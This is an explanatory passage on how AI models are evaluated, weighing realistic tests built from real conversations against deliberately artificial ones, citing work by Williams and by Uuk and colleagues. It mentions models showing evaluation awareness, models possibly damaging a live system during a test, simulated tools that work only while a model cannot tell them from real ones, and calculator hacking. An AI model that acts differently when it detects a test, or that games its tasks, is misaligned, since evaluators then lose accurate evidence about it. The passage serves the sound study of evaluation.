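The case for making tests realistic is strongest for common behaviour in familiar settings. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, their three measures of evaluation awareness were all within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in actual use, while conventional tests were much further off. Most of their largest errors arose because they generated answers differently from the product, a difference engineers can probably reduce. Uuk and colleagues also want tests that more closely resemble real use, and independent evaluators who can revise them as models change.

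A realistic test can still measure the wrong thing. SWE-Bench Pro took its programming tasks from real projects to make them longer and more realistic than its predecessor's. Many of the tasks were broken, partly because the projects' tests had served to check one particular solution rather than every correct one.

A realistic test can also be dangerous. To find out whether an unreleased model would damage a live system, researchers would have to give it access to one, and the model could then cause the damage the test was meant to predict. Simulated tools avoid this danger, but the test stays realistic only as long as the model can't distinguish them from real ones. Uuk and colleagues conclude that responsible researchers may never achieve high external validity for the most dangerous properties. They add that the resulting lack of good evidence would not show that models lack those properties.

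Realistic tests also reflect how people used AI systems when the test conversations were recorded. If a new model can do things that its predecessor couldn't, old conversations won't contain the requests that people will make once they find out. Defenders of realistic tests can reply that companies could keep collecting new conversations and testing again. This works for failures that are mild enough to discover after release, such as calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues still consider deliberately difficult and artificial tests essential for failures that must not happen even once. Such tests can show that a model is able to fail, though they provide little evidence of how often it will.
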